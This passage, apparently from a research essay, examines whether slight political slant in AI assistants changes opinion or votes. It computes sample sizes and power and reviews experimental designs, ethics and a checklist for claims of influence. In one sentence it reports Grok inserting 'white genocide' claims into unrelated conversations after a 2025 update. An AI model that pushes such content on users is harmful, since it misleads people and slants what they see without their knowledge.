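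Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be apparent by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion and stresses how hard it is to know what current systems can do. This is a good argument against dramatic effects but a weak one against the middle case, because nobody could see a shift of 0.1 points in an election result or a poll.

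The two sides disagree most clearly about exposure. Simon's point about attention applies best to a campaign's chatbot, which has to attract users, and less to a default slant, which reaches people who have already asked a question. But few users ask about political issues. On Velez and colleagues' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations, or about one conversation for every five people over eight weeks, and abortion came up in 0.04%. The sceptics have the better evidence for 2026, though exposure will grow if people come to use assistants for politics as they now use search engines. Chen and colleagues likewise do not consider chatbots a substantial threat today, but expect the risk to increase with use.

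The effect on people who do ask is also disputed, and the evidence on whether settled views are harder to shift is mixed. In the field experiment, hidden persuasion worked about equally well on people with strong and weak initial opinions. The open conversation may have moved people with stronger opinions less, but that result depended on the method of analysis. Votes for president are probably more settled than views on a basic income, as the small effects in the American election experiment suggest.

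Accumulation matters more to the worried side, whose argument about long hours of use depends on repeated small effects adding up. The field experiment did not settle whether they do. The remaining input is the net slant across suppliers. The worried side's argument requires that the major assistants continue to lean the same way, as they did in 2025, whereas Simon's argument would hold even if they all did.

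Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on every input. Velez and colleagues describe their measured effect as modest but also write that effects of that size "could matter in a close election". Two people could accept the middle case, in which slant changes one contest in 125 and always helps the same party, and still disagree about how much it matters. One might compare it with the much larger effects of the economy or the choice of candidates and not be very concerned. The other might object that voters can hold a government responsible for the economy but have no vote on how a company trains its assistant.

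## Studies that could establish a population effect

In the middle case, opinion across the electorate shifts by 0.1 percentage points. No experiment on AI persuasion has been large enough to detect a difference that small, and a direct test would need millions of participants. Smaller studies can still measure some of the steps between a slant and a shift in public opinion, such as the effect of a slightly slanted assistant on people who ask it about politics.

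### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5/n). For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference δ has to be 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four studies in five get there. Solving for n gives

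people per group = 2.8² × 0.5 / δ² = 3.92 / δ²

Here δ is a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01.

| Difference to detect | People per group | People per group if earlier answers explain 80% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,840 |
| 0.4 points | 245,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3,920,000 | 784,000 |

The last column shows the benefit of surveying the same people before the experiment. Most of the variation in how people vote in November comes from differences that already existed in September. If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation, researchers can adjust for those answers and need only (1 − R²) times the original sample size.

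The saving can be this large in practice. The final comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* was between groups of 1,154 and 1,412 people. Without adjustment, groups of that size would give a standard error of about 0.040 SD, but the actual figure was 0.018 SD, so earlier answers and other background data must have explained about 80% of the variation. They explained only about half of the variation on the yes-or-no version of the $1,500 question. The saving will probably be smallest in obscure contests, where few people have an earlier opinion to report and slant is likely to matter most.

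Even with this help, the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.05 SD (2.8 × 0.018), or roughly 2 percentage points near an even split. On the yes-or-no question, which had a standard error of 1.36 points, the smallest such effect was 3.8 points. The middle case assumes a shift of 0.4 points among exposed voters, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

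A study needs far fewer participants if it recruits only people who already ask assistants about politics. If a quarter of voters do, a 0.4-point effect on them is a 0.1-point effect on all voters, and detecting the smaller effect takes 16 times as many people. If 8% do, it takes about 156 times as many. Researchers can measure the effect on people who ask and multiply it by the share of voters who do. They have to choose participants by what they asked before the experiment, because the slant could change who keeps asking.

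Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.01 SD and many teams run studies with a standard error of 0.018 SD. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.035 SD in either direction, which is 3.5 times the true effect. About 9% of the studies would produce a significant estimate. Those estimates would average more than four times the true effect in size, and about one in 14 would point the wrong way. If only these studies attract attention, readers will overestimate the effect of a weak slant.

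Researchers could learn a lot by narrowing the range for k, the exponent used to scale a strong slant down to a slight one, without trying to detect 0.1 points. For the Canadian election, the estimate was 1.4 points with a k of 0.5 and 0.46 points with a k of 1. A study could distinguish these two estimates with about 44,000 people per group, or 9,000 if earlier answers explained 80% of the variation. It could use a platform the researchers built, as the eight-week experiment did.

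### Four designs

| Design | What it isolates | Main cost | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider randomly varies the slant | Slant alone, in the product people use | The company's cooperation and very large surveys | The versions also differ in accuracy, length or appeal |
| Researchers encourage people to use one assistant instead of another | The whole difference between two assistants | Weeks of payments | The encouragement itself changes political views |
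| A panel donates conversations and answers surveys | Who meets which slant, and its effect only where slant varies by chance | Recruitment and privacy protection | People who meet more slant already had different views |
| An outside event changes exposure | The effect of that event, such as an update or a ban | Little money, but detailed data on use | Something else changed at the same time |

### When the provider varies the answers

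A company could randomly give some users its ordinary assistant and others a version closer to the stated neutral point. The nearest precedents are the experiments that academics and Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For three months, Facebook showed half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of the eight preregistered measures of attitudes changed significantly, and the researchers ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That is precise for a study of polarisation, but by the usual conversion 0.12 SD is nearly 5 percentage points near an even split. The least certain of the eight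 estimates was for vote choice and views of the candidates.

The team had planned for 24,480 people, enough to detect a 1.6-point change in vote choice among likely voters. The formula above gives 1.8 points for two groups of 12,240. The researchers also scored many answers by how well they matched a participant's own side. This suits a question about echo chambers, but if a slant pushed everyone to the left, liberals' scores would rise, conservatives' would fall, and the average might not move, so a study of slant needs outcomes scored from left to right.

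Larger samples have the same difficulty. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates. According to reading notes on the paper, the researchers cautioned that the study could not rule out small effects on turnout and vote choice. Even if the two samples formed a single experiment with equal groups, the smallest detectable difference under the formula would be about 1.1 points.

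Changing one feature of a product often changes others. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and untrustworthy content. If a more neutral assistant gave longer or duller answers, people might use it less, and the experiment would measure the combined effect of less slant and less use. Auditors should compare the versions for accuracy, length and refusals before the experiment starts, and the company should log how often each group uses the assistant.

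Researchers also need logs to catch faults. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, a server problem briefly weakened the treatment on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day.

Providers can run experiments large enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a percentage point when the outcome is in public records. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 experiment that randomised messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote. The researchers matched 6 million of the users to registration records and estimated that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or about one for every thousand users, and led another 280,000 to vote through the influence of friends.

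If users of a slanted assistant repeat its arguments to friends in the control group, both groups' opinions shift, and the gap between them understates the total effect. Assigning each town a single version of the assistant would reduce this problem, but the estimate's precision would then depend mainly on the number of towns.

### Paying people to switch

Researchers can change what people use without a company's permission. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. 4,965 people finished. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up 0.12 SD more conservative on an overall index (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no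 comparable effect.

With the smaller group, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.12 SD or larger, so the estimate may be too high. Still, the asymmetry is a reason for an assistant trial to recruit users of both products and switch some in each direction. The Facebook experiments only took something away from established users.

Some participants don't follow instructions. A browser extension showed that about 89% of the X participants who installed it were on their assigned feed. If a share c of people comply, the average effect shrinks to c times its size and the study needs 1/c² times as many people to detect it. That is about 1.26 times as many at 89% compliance and four times as many at 50%.

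An experiment that moved ChatGPT users to Gemini and Gemini users to ChatGPT would measure the combined effect of everything that differs between the two, including search, tone and accuracy. To attribute the result to slant, researchers could test several pairs of assistants and many issues. If opinion moved most on the issues where the answers differed most in slant, other explanations would become less likely.

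A related design pays people to stop using a product. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) assigned 27% of 19,857 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks for $150. The others were paid $25 to deactivate for one week. Because both groups left Facebook for a time, they had less reason to guess what the researchers expected. These payments alone would cost about $1.2 million if everyone complied. Meta had invited 10.6 million people, about 530 for each participant. At that rate, finding the 98,000 people needed to detect a shift of 0.4 points would take more than 50 million invitations, though more people would probably volunteer for a study that only changed some of an assistant's answers.

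A deactivation study compares people who use a product with people who stop using it, so it would not isolate the effect of an assistant's slant. It also would not show what would happen if everyone stopped at once, because news outlets and campaigns would then change their behaviour too.

### BallotBot

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot during a real election. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three ballot propositions: a higher minimum wage, wider local powers to control rents, or tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half got a chatbot that drew its answers from the official voter guide, and half got the guide as a web page.

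Chatbot users answered 89% of the detailed quiz questions correctly, compared with 76% for readers of the guide, when both groups had their source open. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same. Ash and colleagues questioned participants again after the election and found no clear effect on turnout or votes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the chatbot | Standard error | Effect detectable with 80% power |
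|---|---|---|---|
| Voted on the assigned proposition | −0.7 points | 2.3 | 6.4 points |
| Voted yes on the minimum wage | 1.0 points | 5.6 | 16 points |
| Voted yes on rent control | 8.6 points | 6.8 | 19 points |
| Voted yes on tougher penalties | 9.0 points | 6.3 | 18 points |

The minimum-wage proposition lost with about 49% of the vote, so a shift of about one point would have passed it. The trial would have missed an effect of about ten points more than half the time. Only 913 of the 1,463 participants answered the last survey, and each estimate of a yes vote is based on 218 to 262 people.

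A shift toward voting yes is also not necessarily a shift to the left. If the left-leaning answers are yes on wages and rents and no on tougher penalties, the three estimates combine to a shift of about −0.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 points either way. In any case, the trial did not test slant, because it gave both groups the same official information and varied only the format.

With a small change, the BallotBot experiment could test the effect of a slight slant. Two versions of the chatbot could draw on the same guide and give the same facts but put a different argument first. The test would cover contests in which voters have little other information, and both groups would have the same kind of conversation. Researchers would need many more participants and a more natural reason for them to ask questions. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that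 participants had pasted in, and only about 13% of participants went back to their source in the following week.

### Donated conversations

A panel whose members share their conversations and answer surveys could connect what an assistant told each person with how that person voted. Neither surveys alone nor company logs contain both pieces of information. The Center for Information Technology Policy's audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts offers a model for protecting privacy. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed sensitive details.

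Such a panel can measure exposure and slant well, but simple comparisons within it are weak evidence of influence, because people who receive left-leaning answers may have asked left-leaning questions. Participants may also hide their most political conversations, and browser extensions miss what people do in phone apps. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, only 599 of the 4,965 people who finished were running the extension at the end.

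ChatGPT's answers to the same question already vary by chance, so some people get a more slanted answer than others. Researchers could resend a donated question many times, average the slant of the replies, and test whether people whose own reply leaned further left than that average later moved left. The test would fail if the resent question lacked the earlier conversation or stored memory that had shaped the original answer, or if users asked again until they got an answer they liked. The differences in slant would also be small, so the panel would have to be very large.

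### Updates, outages, bans and defaults

A model update can change an assistant's slant overnight. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Researchers could compare how opinions shifted among Grok users after such a change with how they shifted among users of other assistants. But a change this conspicuous becomes news, so people who never use Grok hear about it too.

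A less publicized update would be a better test if someone had asked the assistant the same questions every day and recorded the answers. The test would still fail if the update also made the assistant more accurate or more popular. If a company released an update to randomly chosen users first, comparing them with other users would be nearly as good as a planned experiment.

Outages remove the assistant entirely, so they measure the effect of having an assistant rather than the effect of its slant. They are also brief, so they affect few voters. Suppose 8% of voters consult an assistant during the campaign, and a tenth of them would have used it on the evening it fails. The outage then affects 0.8% of voters. If it changes support among them by 0.4 points, overall support changes by about 0.003 points.

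A ban lasts longer, but people may evade it or move to another assistant with a similar slant. Governments also ban products for political reasons, at times when opinion may already be changing. Researchers would need to show that, before the ban, opinion was moving in parallel in the places with and without it.

A phone's default assistant is somewhat like Fox News's channel number, since both influence what people use or watch without being chosen for political reasons. Comparing owners of different phone brands would not be enough to isolate the assistant's effect, because the brands attract people of different ages and incomes. A software update that changed the default for existing owners would provide more convincing evidence, unless it also changed their news app or search engine.

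Variation in election results limits how small an effect researchers could detect from any of these events. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared thousands of towns within congressional districts, and their estimate still had a standard error of about 0.15 points. A study with that standard error has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.43 points, more than four times the middle case.

### Measuring opinions and votes

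Because ballots are secret, researchers can check whether someone voted but not for whom. Allcott and colleagues matched participants in their deactivation experiment to state voting records and public records of campaign donations, so their finding of almost no effect on turnout is more reliable than one based on self-reports. Researchers who recruit from state voter files, as Velez and colleagues did, could check turnout in the same way.

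People's answers about voting can depend on whether they are asked if they intend to vote or if they voted. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that an AI voter guide raised the intention to vote in a trial with 2,474 Californians and Texans. BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people reported voting, perhaps partly because 93% of the control group already reported voting for president.

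Precinct results include every vote cast and avoid survey dropout. They are useful only if whole precincts differ in their exposure to the slant, and they cannot show which voters changed.

Most studies of vote choice will rely on repeated surveys. Asking people to rate their warmth towards a candidate from 0 to 100 gives more information than asking them to choose between two candidates. Before any adjustment, detecting a shift of 0.01 SD in these ratings takes about 157,000 people per group, compared with 245,000 for the equivalent shift of 0.4 percentage points in vote choice. Surveys still need the vote question, because a shift in warmth may not change anyone's vote.

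People drop out of studies that survey them repeatedly. Only 61% of Baum and colleagues' participants remained by the third survey. At that rate, a study that needs 98,000 people at the end has to start with about 160,000. Dropout that differs between groups is a bigger problem than high dropout, because if people who disagree with the slant leave the study, the remaining group will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. In the eight-week experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey.

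### Registration, placebo topics and access to data

A study that measures many outcomes will produce some significant results by chance, so researchers should publish their main outcome and statistical test in advance. Allcott and colleagues found that deactivating Facebook may have reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but the result missed their preregistered significance threshold, so it is only suggestive. Ash and colleagues also registered their outcomes before the first survey.

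Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan. One was a check on the conversation data that they ran about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. Because they disclose this, readers can decide how much weight to give the analyses that depended on the check.

A placebo topic is one on which the slant should not affect opinion. If an assistant leans left on immigration but is neutral on space exploration, opinions about space exploration should not change. If they do, the groups probably differed for some other reason. For a general political slant, researchers need topics on which an audit has found no difference between the versions of the assistant, and they should name these topics before collecting data.

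Working with a company gives researchers access but makes them depend on it. In the 2020 collaboration, Meta could not block publication, it did not pay the academics, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis. The academics still relied on Facebook's own software to classify users' politics. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that dependence but could test only the two feeds that X already offered.

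A third approach is to change what appears on the user's screen. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment that, without X's help, reordered posts for 1,256 of its users during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension could similarly alter an assistant's answers, for example by swapping the order of two arguments. This would isolate the effect of a slight slant in a product people already use, but only when they use it in a browser.

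### Consent and the risk to an election

An experiment that changes an assistant's political answers could change votes. If 49,000 people used a slanted version and it raised one candidate's support by 0.4 percentage points, that candidate would gain about 196 votes. These votes would almost certainly not change any result if spread across a whole country, but they could reverse a 322-vote lead in one congressional district, like the one in Minnesota, because taking 196 votes from an opponent shifts the margin by 392. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting nationally, excluding close contests, or assigning equal numbers of people to versions that lean in opposite directions.

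For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. They also planned to stop the experiment before the election if certain measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected. A similar study of assistants would make some people's answers more neutral and leave everyone else's unchanged. This is easier to defend than adding slant, but it measures only the effect of removing slant.

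Consent also affects the result. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about bias reduced persuasion by about a quarter, so a detailed consent form could make a slant's effect look weaker than it is in ordinary use. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that political answers may vary, let them withdraw at any time, and explain afterward exactly what was changed.

### A checklist for claims about influence

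1. **Comparison.** The control group should have used a neutral version of the same assistant.
2. **Chance.** Look for a random assignment or an outside event that decided who met the slant.
3. **Exposure.** The researchers should have measured the slant of the answers and counted how many people received them.
4. **Sensitivity.** Multiply the standard error by 2.8 to find the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect. "No effect" means little if smaller effects would matter.
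5. **Size.** Be wary of a large effect that is barely significant in a small study.
6. **Outcome and date.** A change in attitude a few minutes after a conversation is not a change in votes on election day.
7. **Population.** An effect on people who ask about politics has to be multiplied by their share of voters before it describes an electorate.
8. **Safeguards.** Check for advance registration, placebo topics that did not move, similar dropout in every group, and a company that could not block the results.
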